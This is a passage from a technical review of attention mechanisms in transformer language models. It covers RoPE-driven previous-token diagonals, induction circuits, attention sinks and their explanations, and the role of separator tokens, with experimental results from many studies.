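If the sum of cosines produces the diagonal, changing the rotations should weaken the diagonal. Cheng and colleagues divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow groups, then recalculated the attention weights with six pairs from one group at a time left unrotated. In a previous-token head in layer 14 of Llama 3, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.08 when the six pairs came from the fast group, but stayed at 0.51 or above when they came from the medium or slow group. The strongest previous-token heads in Gemma and Qwen2.5 showed similar changes.

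The evidence is less clear for Gemma's weaker diagonals. In eight of the twelve reported Gemma cases, the score changed by about the same amount whichever group was left unrotated, and for the head at distance 4 it rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The importance of the fast pairs is therefore well supported for strong diagonals in all three models, but not for every head above the threshold.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) had already found that Gemma's same-token and previous-token heads rely on the fastest pairs, although most of its heads mainly use slow ones. A pair that turns by one radian per token clearly distinguishes neighbouring positions, while one that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian barely changes between them, so it is more suitable for matching content at any distance.

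A head can also use both position and content. One Gemma head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token of the text, so the diagonal in its attention map is only a few isolated cells. Barbero and colleagues found that the head uses fast pairs to attend to the previous token and slow ones to attend to the first token by default.

They also proved that a head with no position encoding can't learn a diagonal. If the same token fills every position, all the keys are identical, so the head can't weight one distance above another. Position information can also come from sources other than RoPE. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) examined previous-token heads in seven models, four of which don't use RoPE. GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo add a learned position vector to each token's starting vector, so a head can match neighbouring position vectors.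 BLOOM adjusts the logits directly according to distance.

### How training selects a distance

Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, some key makes the RoPE logit peak at that distance. RoPE by itself therefore doesn't explain why so many heads attend to the previous token. That preference must come from training, and Cheng and colleagues proved a theorem about how it can arise in a small model.

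The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Each prompt alternates inputs and labels (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ...) and ends with an input whose label the model has to predict. The labels in a prompt all follow the same linear rule, which changes between prompts. Since the inputs come from a small fixed set, the last one has almost certainly appeared earlier in the prompt, so the model can find that occurrence and copy its label.

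The theorem assumes that the tokens' vectors lie on a cone, so each has a shared component and a component for its content. It also assumes that the cosines for the shared component add up to nearly a pulse, high at one point and flat elsewhere, and that the pairs that carry content hardly rotate. Under these assumptions, gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a model's weights step by step to reduce its error, trains the first layer to attend almost entirely to the previous token. This brings each input to the position of its label. The second layer then learns to attend to the labels whose inputs match the last input, and the error becomes small.

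The theorem shows that these conditions are sufficient in a simplified setting, but not that large models acquired their diagonals this way. Some of the simplifications also make this result more likely. For example, the first layer's queries and keys can use only the shared component, so its head couldn't have learned to attend by content. Training also adjusts the two layers one after the other and keeps most of the other matrices fixed.

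The theorem suggests why distance 1 is so common. In these prompts, every label comes one place after its input, so reading one token back reduces the error. Cheng and colleagues say that, by the same reasoning, labels placed Δ tokens after their inputs would produce a diagonal at distance Δ. In ordinary text, the previous token is probably the most useful one to read, and not only for copying.

Training can also produce a previous-token head in other ways. Each cosine in the formula is the sum of a symmetric part, which is the same for tokens Δ places back and Δ places ahead, and an antisymmetric part, which has opposite signs for the two. Without the antisymmetric part, the logits in the worked example would be 6.14 at distance 0 and 5.13 at distance 1, so the head would mainly attend to the current token. Li trained two-layer RoPE models with a penalty that suppressed the antisymmetric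 part. These models took about 1.4 times as long to learn to complete repeated sequences, but they still formed a previous-token head. Its curve had a different shape but also peaked one token back.

### Diagonals hundreds of tokens away

Cheng and colleagues also looked for diagonals at distances from 500 to 5,000. They skipped distances 5 to 499 because the meaning of nearby words influences the attention weights too much there. For the long distances they lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.001, and heads in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 passed it.

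They compare this threshold with 0.0002, the weight that each token would get if one row spread its weight evenly over 5,000 tokens. But the slash score also averages over shorter rows, where an even share is larger. Row i gives each token 1/i, so in a prompt of N tokens the expected score is about

ln(N/Δ)/(N − Δ)

For 6,000 tokens and a distance of 1,000, this comes to 0.00036, so the threshold is less than three times the score of a head that attends evenly to all available tokens.

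Some of the reported cases are close to that level. A head in the first layer of Llama 3 scored 0.0012 at distance 685 on ordinary text and 0.0006 on random tokens, compared with 0.0004 if attention were spread evenly. Another, in the first layer of Qwen2.5, passed the threshold at every distance from 912 to 930, which is a broad band rather than a line. Others are much clearer, such as a Qwen2.5 head in layer 6 that scored 0.0075 at distance 2,294, about 29 times the even share, and 0.023 on random tokens.

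Some heads therefore do prefer certain long distances, and the sum of cosines predicts that such peaks can occur. These peaks are much weaker than the diagonals at distance 1, and even the clearest holds less than 1 percent of the head's attention weight on ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether a model uses the information its heads read at these distances.

### The induction circuit

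The best understood use of a previous-token head is to help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared and "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is likely to follow. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers that continues sequences this way. The first is a previous-token head. The second, called the induction head, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

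In the sequence A B C D A B C D, where each letter is a token, the previous-token head adds information about B to the residual stream at the first C. At the second B, the induction head's query matches keys that encode B as the preceding token. The first C has such a key, so the induction head attends to it and raises the probability that C comes next.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
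|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |
| Previous-token head attends to position | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Induction head attends to position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both heads produce a diagonal. The previous-token head always attends at a distance of 1, while the induction head attends at a distance of 3 in this example because the second B is at position 6 and the first C is at position 3. Repeating a block of N tokens puts the induction head's diagonal at a distance of N − 1. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this to identify induction heads, by repeating a sequence of 1,000 tokens and measuring the average attention weight at a distance of 999.

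The induction head's diagonal exists only where text repeats. If two other tokens separated the copies, as in A B C D X Y A B C D, its distance would be 5. Tokens in the first copy have no earlier match, and *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that such heads then often attend to the first token, which gives a column. Only the previous-token head is a case of slash dominance, although Cheng and colleagues describe the induction circuit as a special case of it. The induction head finds its target by content, and its diagonal is straight because the tokens appear in the same order in both copies.

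Olsson and colleagues found an induction head in their 40-layer model that also helped with translation. On a text repeated in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next. Its attention map had an irregular diagonal because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word.

The circuit needs two layers because a key in the first layer contains information only about its own token. Olsson and colleagues tested this by letting each head mix each token's key with the previous token's key, which supplies the information that would otherwise come from a previous-token head. One-layer models normally make little use of earlier text, but with this change they learned to use it, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training than usual.

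### Removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, or how much a model benefits from earlier text, as the difference between its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning. In-context learning also fell in small models with MLPs, but the researchers considered the evidence only suggestive that induction heads were its main cause in those models. They did not remove heads from their largest models.

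Li tested the diagonal more directly in larger models. For one head at a time, Li removed the part of the RoPE rotation that distinguishes tokens before a position from tokens after it, then measured the loss on repeated random sequences. In each of the three models, Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, the head with the largest effect on the loss was one of the two strongest previous-token heads.

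| Model | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

For Llama 3, this means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 74 to 40 percent. The head responsible is the same layer 14 head whose diagonal nearly disappeared when Cheng and colleagues left fast pairs unrotated. Together, the two experiments connect the rotation to the diagonal and the diagonal to copying sequences.

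Li's results also show that a diagonal by itself is weak evidence of a head's importance. Between 92 and 99 percent of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01, including the other strong previous-token heads. These heads may substitute for one another, or serve purposes that a test with random tokens doesn't reveal.

Previous-token heads also matter for tasks other than literal copying. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 teach a model to add one to every sum. Disabling the previous-token heads of Gemma-2 9B made the model go back almost completely to ordinary addition. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the output of all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on made-up token sequences. A model with 3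 billion parameters did much worse than it had with those heads intact, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that this depends on how in-context learning is defined. They studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shared by a prompt's examples. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts. A head scored highly if this helped restore the right answer.

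Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each type while sparing the top heads of the other. They gave the models ten solved examples of a task followed by a new question. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it considerably. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three newer models. Two of these, one that gained layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than the third, a standard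 model.

Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training and change later, but they never saw the reverse. They suggest that simple copying may help a model learn the more abstract mechanism that function-vector heads use.

Models also seem to have more than one kind of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a word. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the token-copying heads left the model's accuracy at giving synonyms unchanged. In a Pythia model, which had far less training data, disabling these heads also made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, so the two kinds may not be fully separate in that model.

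## Why do so many tokens attend to the first token?

In most language models with causal attention, many heads give the largest share of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) discovered how much models depend on this while trying to reduce memory use. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. To limit this growth, Xiao and colleagues tried keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

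| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A value of 5.40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A value above 5,000 means it can barely predict the text. Keeping four tokens from the start of the book restored normal performance, and replacing them with four newlines worked almost as well, so the content of those tokens hardly matters.

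Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks and attributed the collapse to the softmax, which enlarges the weights on all the remaining tokens when one is dropped, as in an attention knockout. If the first token had 0.9 of a head's weight, dropping it makes each of the other weights ten times as large. Later layers then receive outputs unlike any in training. With the first token kept in memory, perplexity was about 15 in MPT-7B and about 12 in Falcon-7B. Without it, perplexity rose to 460 in MPT-7B but only to 17.9 in Falcon-7B.

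### How common sinks are

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed a measure that several later papers use. For a head and a text of T tokens, they average the first column of the attention map:

α₁ = (1/T) Σ A_{i1}, with i running from 1 to T

A head counts as a sink head if its α₁ exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the share of the model's heads that are sink heads. The texts are 64 tokens long. A head that spread its attention evenly over such a text would have an α₁ of about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that. The table gives sink rates in percent.

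| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Sinks still appear when the text is made of random tokens, which fits the newline result. In three models, they vanish when the text repeats a single token. Gu and colleagues proved that in models with RoPE, and in some others, such a text produces identical vectors at every position, so no position can stand out as a sink. GPT-2 keeps its sinks, probably because it uses learned position vectors.

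*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model. The first token received 46.7 percent of the attention weight averaged over all layers, and 83 percent in one layer.

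In many models, every text starts with the same special marker, so the sink could be caused by the marker or by its position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separates the two by swapping the marker with the token at position 16. In Llama-2-7B, the sink rate at the first position fell only from 93.2 to 91.8 percent with an ordinary token there. The marker also acted as a sink at its new position, so both the marker and the position matter. The method for encoding position seems to matter much less. Gu and colleagues trained small models with six methods, including no position encoding, and sinks formed in all of them.

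### The no-op account

The most widely held explanation is that sinks let a head do almost nothing. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even if no token is useful to it. If a token's value vector is close to zero, weight on that token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In a causal model, the first token is a convenient choice because every later position can attend to it.

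This account requires the first token to have a small value, since otherwise the head would add a large value to tokens throughout the text. Gu and colleagues found this in Llama-3-8B, where the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, set the first token's value to exactly zero and saw a negligible loss of performance.

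The account also predicts that a head should use the sink only when it has nothing to contribute. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a clear example in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. On Wikipedia articles, nearly all of this head's weight falls on the first token, while on GitHub code its attention map shows varied links between tokens. Setting the head's output to zero made the model considerably worse at predicting code but barely affected its predictions on Wikipedia text. The paper calls the head active on code and dormant on prose. The Gemma head described earlier, which attends to a preceding apostrophe if there is one and otherwise to the first token, switches in the same way from one token to the next. In that head, the first token has the smallest value and the apostrophe the largest.

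To see how such a head develops, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one head on an artificial task. Most characters follow the one before them with fixed probabilities, taken from Shakespeare. The exceptions come after three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, each of which is followed by a copy of the character before it. In the trained model, the MLP handled the fixed probabilities and the head handled the copying. The head attended to the preceding token at a trigger and to the first token everywhere else.

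Their analysis of the training process describes a feedback loop. Away from the triggers, any value the head adds makes the prediction worse, so gradient descent shifts weight towards the token with the smallest value. Once most of the weight falls on that token, its remaining value is the main disturbance, and training shrinks it further. This makes the token an even better place for unneeded weight. In the simplified equations, the sink's logit grows as half the logarithm of the training time. A similar pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, whose developers published copies of the model from many stages of training. In layer 24, the combined weight on the first token and the full stop rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1, while the two tokens' values shrank.

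The equations also have stable solutions without a strong sink, so they explain how a sink can grow but not why one must.

### The mixing account

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that a sink limits how much attention averages tokens together across the whole model. Each attention layer mixes an average over other tokens into a token's vector. After many layers, the vectors can become so alike that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart, a problem known as oversmoothing.

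They support this with a bound on how strongly a change in one token can affect another token's vector in the last layer. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each route from the changed token to the affected one, then adds up the results for all routes. In a causal model, the opening token can attend only to itself, so no route from any other token passes through it. Attention weight on the opening token therefore weakens the routes between other tokens.

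They then changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. When they removed the opening marker, the change altered the vectors of other tokens much more, and the attention maps became smoother. This shows that Gemma mixes more information between tokens without its usual sink. It is weaker evidence about why the sink exists, because removing a marker the model expects can disturb it in other ways too.

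A further prediction is that larger models and models trained on longer texts need stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues report both effects. They found the effect of size in the Llama 3.1 family, where about 80 percent of heads in the 405-billion-parameter version form strong sinks. Gu and colleagues compared model sizes in five families, but Pythia was the only one in which larger models had more sinks. Their test used short texts and a low threshold, and rates in Llama were already above 90 percent, which left little room for an increase.

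In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) tested the premise that spreading attention makes token vectors more alike. They found that it usually does, although in theory a head's value and output matrices could push the vectors apart again. When they replaced the attention maps of Llama-3-8B with evenly spread ones, the average similarity between token vectors rose significantly, and the same happened in other models. About half the heads met a condition under which more even attention always increases similarity, and few met the condition for the opposite.

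This result supports the claim that heads must limit mixing. But a head in which every token attends to itself avoids mixing just as well, so the mixing account alone doesn't explain why the weight goes to the first token. The mixing account is also compatible with the no-op account, since heads that do nothing are one way for a deep model to mix less.

### The very large vector

Other research examines the first token's vector in the residual stream. In many models, a few of the numbers in this vector become hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. Researchers call these numbers massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them to layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the MLP suddenly enlarges the first token's vector. The large numbers persist because each later layer only adds to the residual stream.

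*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a vector can produce a sink. Before each attention layer, the model divides every vector by its length. If a vector has a few enormous entries, this shrinks all its other entries to almost nothing, so the result is nearly the same in every text. Each head computes a nearly constant key from it, and training can align the queries with that key. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP of the second layer adds the enormous entries and the MLP of the second-to-last layer cancels them. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' earlier finding that the model attends heavily to the first token in all layers except the bottom two.

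*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) offers a reason why this happens to the first token. Every later token averages several values, which evens out their differences, just as the average of many dice rolls varies less than a single roll. The first token attends only to itself, so its output keeps a high variance, which activates the MLP neurons that produce the large numbers. Two interventions support this explanation. Changing the mask so that another token could not average, or directly amplifying that token's variance, created a sink at its position. The explanation also fits the texts that repeat one token, because averaging identical values leaves them unchanged, so every position behaves like the first.

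Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks result from the first token's rigid vector, not from the softmax. They masked numbers in this vector before it entered the attention layers, choosing those that the model's normalisation amplifies most. Masking 10 percent raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91. Masking 100 percent lowered it to 37.89, but fine-tuning the model with the full mask brought it back to 62.24. The trained model therefore relies on the vector, but fine-tuning can greatly reduce that reliance.

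Several results count against the stronger claim that the large vector causes sinks in general. Shi and colleagues observed a sink in the attention part of layer 7, which runs before the MLP that enlarges the vector. Sun and colleagues changed how their models normalise vectors, which suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Guo and colleagues' one-layer transformer had a sink but no large vector. In deeper versions, replacing Adam, the usual training algorithm, with plain gradient descent removed the large vector but not the sink. But when Guo and colleagues zeroed the first layer of a small model that had a large vector, the sink in the next attention layer disappeared. Sinks in trained models therefore seem to usually form through the large vector, but these results don't show how sinks benefit the models.

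### When a sink is necessary

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax transformers can't solve a certain task without an attention sink. Each sequence in the task opens with a marker, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the token vectors after the marker, up to and including the trigger's own, and at every other position it must output zero.

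The theorem concerns a single layer of softmax attention. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level below which every such model has a sink in the following sense: with probability at least 1 − δ, each position other than the trigger gives the marker a weight of at least 1 − ε. The argument can be followed on a sequence of three tokens:

1. The marker can read only itself and must output zero, so its value is close to zero.
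2. An ordinary token in second place reads the marker and itself. Its output must also be zero, so either its weight on itself or its own value must be close to zero.
3. If the third token is the trigger, it needs the second token's value to compute the average. That value can't be close to zero, so the second token must put its weight on the marker.

Longer sequences reduce to this case because adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the weights of the existing tokens. The attention sink is necessary because a token's value can't be zero for one token that attends to it and informative for another.

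Ran-Milo also constructed a layer that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the marker outside the trigger. It uses ReLU attention, which replaces each negative logit with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, so a row can be entirely zero. In experiments, trained softmax models developed strong sinks on this task, but ReLU models did not.

This strongly supports the no-op account, but the result has limits. The models have no MLPs, and for models with several layers the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Although this task requires sinks, some sinks in large models may form for other reasons. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) derives conditions under which the optimisation dynamics themselves push all rows of a softmax towards the first token during training.

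Súkeník and colleagues prove more broadly that, under certain conditions, a head outputs zero for a token exactly when that token attends fully to the first one. They assume that, for each token, the head should either add nothing (a dormant token) or add the vector of an earlier token (a copying token). They also assume that the first token's value is zero, that the vectors in a text are either linearly independent or all on one side of a plane through the origin, and that the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs.

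One direction of the result follows because putting all the weight on a zero value makes the weighted sum zero. Proving the other direction requires ruling out two other ways to get zero. A dormant token could attend to itself if its own value were zero, but later tokens may need to copy that value. It could also attend to several tokens whose values cancel, but vectors can't cancel if they are linearly independent or all lie on one side of a plane through the origin. This last condition held in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, where the vectors of all other tokens pointed away from the first token's. Ran-Milo's proof assumes that any two tokens that appear together in a text could also appear in second and third place, but this proof doesn't need that assumption.

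### Why attending to the first token costs less

A head could also stop tokens from mixing by having each token attend to itself, and some heads do this. Súkeník and colleagues found that at least 40 percent of the attention weight lies on the main diagonal in 9.5 percent of Gemma 7B's heads, 6 percent of GPT-2 medium's and 0.6 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. They argue that sinks are more common because they are easier to represent.

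Training usually penalises large numbers in the model's matrices through a term called weight decay, and a sink can need smaller numbers than self-attention. Suppose a text has n tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other, and the favoured token in each row needs a logit of κ. For a sink, the query and key matrices only have to recognise one token, and their combined size is κ√n. For self-attention, they have to match each token with itself and distinguish it from all the others, and their combined size is κn. With 100 tokens, that is 10κ for a sink and 100κ for self-attention.

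A full comparison of attending to itself with attending to a sink has to include the rest of the layer. A token that attends to itself receives an update, which may be useful. If the token attends to a sink instead, the MLP has to supply that update, which takes extra resources. If the update would be harmful, the token has to use the sink. For a version of Guo's copying task, Súkeník and colleagues derived a condition under which the sink needs fewer resources overall. They also trained single layers on the task. Beyond 100 tokens, the resources needed for tokens to attend to themselves grew almost in proportion to the length of the text, while those needed for the sink hardly grew. They haven't yet proved the full comparison for models with RoPE.

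In an earlier experiment by Gu and colleagues on a model with about 60 million parameters, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads that were sinks from 18.2 to 41.1 percent, as one would expect if training favours solutions with small weights. But 15.2 percent of heads were sinks even without weight decay, so it can't be the only cause. At much higher weight decay, the model trained poorly and the sinks disappeared.

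### When sinks appear in training

In the same small model, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and strengthened as training continued. Their position depended on the training data. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of each training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink moved there. Early position seems to be only one reason a token becomes a sink. A token whose vector is reliably the same also makes a good sink, which may help explain why some punctuation marks become sinks.

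Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters each through ten stages of training. The share of heads that attend to the first token jumped from 7 to 70 percent between two consecutive stages in OLMo 1B, but rose gradually in Pythia 1B and OLMoE. OLMo and OLMoE needed a tenth to a twentieth as many training tokens to form induction heads as to form sinks, so the two developments are separate.

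None of the three models had any such heads in their first two layers at any stage. Xu attributes this to the architecture. The absence also fits the finding that an early MLP usually has to enlarge the first token's vector before heads can use it as a sink. Gemma's apostrophe head is an exception, since it is in the first layer. Gemma's texts begin with a fixed marker, which a head may be able to detect from its starting vector alone.

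### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If sinks exist because a softmax head has no other way to add almost nothing to the output, then giving it another way should make them disappear. Gu and colleagues tried several changes in their small model. For the versions without normalisation, they rescaled the attention weights afterwards so that the sink rates could be compared.

| Attention | Sink rate at first token (%) | Loss |
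|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Extra learned token before the text | 0.0 | 3.72 |
| Extra learned key with a value of zero | 0.0 | 3.72 |
| Extra learned value, no key | 17.5 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid weights that need not sum to 1 | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid weights scaled to sum to 1 | 30.2 | 3.74 |

Adding a learned key with a zero value removes the sink from the first token, and the added key became a sink in 73.3 percent of heads. When the key had a fixed value instead, making that value larger moved the sink back to the first token. The no-op account predicts this, because a large value would disturb the output. The model with the extra key also had no massive activations.

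The two sigmoid rows isolate the effect of requiring the weights to sum to 1. A sigmoid turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks nearly vanished without the requirement and returned with it. In a model with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without the requirement reduced the sink rate from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the softmax isn't responsible. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* connects the two views, since it also finds that the first token loses its unusual variance when the weights need not sum to 1.

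Whether a model stops relying on its first tokens depends on how it is given another place to put attention. Xiao and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models, including one with a constant 1 added to the softmax denominator, which acts like an extra token with a fixed logit of 0 and a value of zero. This model still depended on its first tokens, and its perplexity rose to 29,214 when it kept only recent ones. Another model, trained with a learned sink token, stayed stable when it kept just that token and the recent ones. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned number in place of the fixed logit, so it can adapt to that head's other logits. Fu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 as having the same design.

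Gates are the other common remedy. A gate multiplies the output of a head by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. Fu and colleagues show that an ordinary sink already works this way. If the first token has a value of zero and receives a weight of s, the head's output is

(1 − s) × (weighted average of the other tokens' values)

A weight of 0.9 on the sink therefore acts as a gate of 0.1. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, cited by Rizwan and colleagues, adding an explicit gate to each head reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the average of the largest activations from about 1,053 to 94. On a test with texts of 128,000 tokens, longer than those in training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. A single gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations, but it left 30.1 percent of attention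 on the first token. Evidently, each head's output needs to be reduced separately, and shrinking the large activations isn't enough to remove the sink. Rizwan and colleagues did not see the effect of gating in their own models, which had only about a million parameters.

Replacing the softmax altogether has worked less well in large models. Softpick, a modified function that can assign a weight of exactly zero, needs no sink and performs almost as well as the softmax in small models. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) reports that it performs worse than the softmax in larger ones, which Softpick's inventors attribute to heads that stop working during training.

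Many heads contribute very little even in models without a first-token sink. Fu and colleagues averaged the gates of all heads in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, where the gates are explicit. In each model, some heads were consistently active and many others contributed very little. In Llama, the attention map of such an inactive head has a bright first column. In Qwen3-Next, the gate acts after the weighted sum, so an inactive head's map can still show many links between ordinary tokens.

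## Do separator tokens hold a summary of the text before them?

Apart from the first token, the brightest columns in an attention map often fall on separator tokens, which mark boundaries in the text. These include commas, full stops, newlines and special markers. Blocks also tend to start or end at separators. One main explanation is that a separator collects information about the segment it closes, so later tokens can attend to this summary instead of the individual words. The other is the no-op account, in which separators, like the first token, are places where heads put weight when they have nothing to contribute.

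### Measuring the alignment

One simple measure of a head's preference for separators is their share of its attention weight divided by their share of the tokens. If a passage of 100 tokens contains 12 separators, and they receive 45 percent of the head's attention weight, the ratio is 0.45/0.12 = 3.75. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. The other 88 tokens share the remaining 55 percent, so the average separator gets six times as much weight as the average other token.

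A sink at the first token can hide this preference. If the first token takes half of the weight and the separators take 45 percent of the rest, the separators have 22.5 percent of the total and the ratio falls to 1.9. It makes sense to leave the first token out. Causal attention also favours separators near the start of a text, so a stricter comparison sets each row's weight on separators against the share of separators among the tokens that row's position can read.

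BERT attends very strongly to separator tokens. Clark and colleagues used passages that were mostly 128 tokens long, with a special marker called SEP after each of two paragraphs. Evenly spread attention would give the two markers 1/64 of the weight, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half. Heads in the deepest layers attended mostly to full stops and commas instead. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that language tags and punctuation also draw high attention in NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. In that model, the attention depends on the token's identity rather than its position, and punctuation marks receive attention in proportion to their frequency in the training text.

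For current causal models, the evidence is often a few heatmaps. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows maps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct processing a maths problem, in which commas and full stops stand out as bright columns. The paper infers that separators store the content of their segments. A bright column isn't enough to show this, because a no-op, where later tokens attend to a separator without taking useful information from it, would produce the same column. To pass on a summary, a separator must first attend to the words of its segment, which would show up in its own row. Later tokens must then attend to the separator, which produces the column, and the separator's value must carry information that affects the output.

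### BERT's SEP marker

Clark and colleagues doubted that BERT's SEP markers hold a summary of the text. At the two markers, attention heads put more than 90 percent of their weight on the markers themselves, so they collected little from the paragraphs. Heads with a known function also attended to SEP when that function didn't apply. For example, the head that links direct objects to their verbs mostly attends to SEP when the current word isn't a noun.

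They then calculated the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. Attending slightly more or less to SEP hardly changes what BERT predicts, as you would expect if attending to SEP is a no-op. The estimate doesn't cover large changes, such as removing all the weight on SEP.

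Unlike a comma, SEP also appears in every input, and BERT's training never masks it, so attention heads can use it more reliably. The finding may not apply to ordinary punctuation, although a full stop can also act as a sink, as in the OLMo-7B layer described earlier.

### Keeping only the separators

Chen and colleagues tested their idea with a mask that lets each position read only the first few tokens of the text, all earlier separators and the n nearest tokens. Suppose the text is "ABC,DE.FG", with each character as one token, and the mask keeps one initial token and a window of two tokens, counting the current one. At G, a head can then read A, the comma, the full stop, F and G. Information about B, C, D or E has to reach G through another token.

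They applied the mask to every head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training, with three initial tokens and a window of 256. The separators were nine common characters, including commas, full stops and newlines. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). The percentages in brackets are the share of stored keys and values each method kept.

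| Tokens that remain readable | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8 (100%) | 65.7 (100%) |
| First 3, separators, nearest 256 | 77.2 (47%) | 64.7 (45%) |
| First 3, every fourth token, nearest 256 | 72.7 (49%) | 62.9 (53%) |
| First 3, every fifth token, nearest 256 | 70.4 (46%) | 62.3 (50%) |
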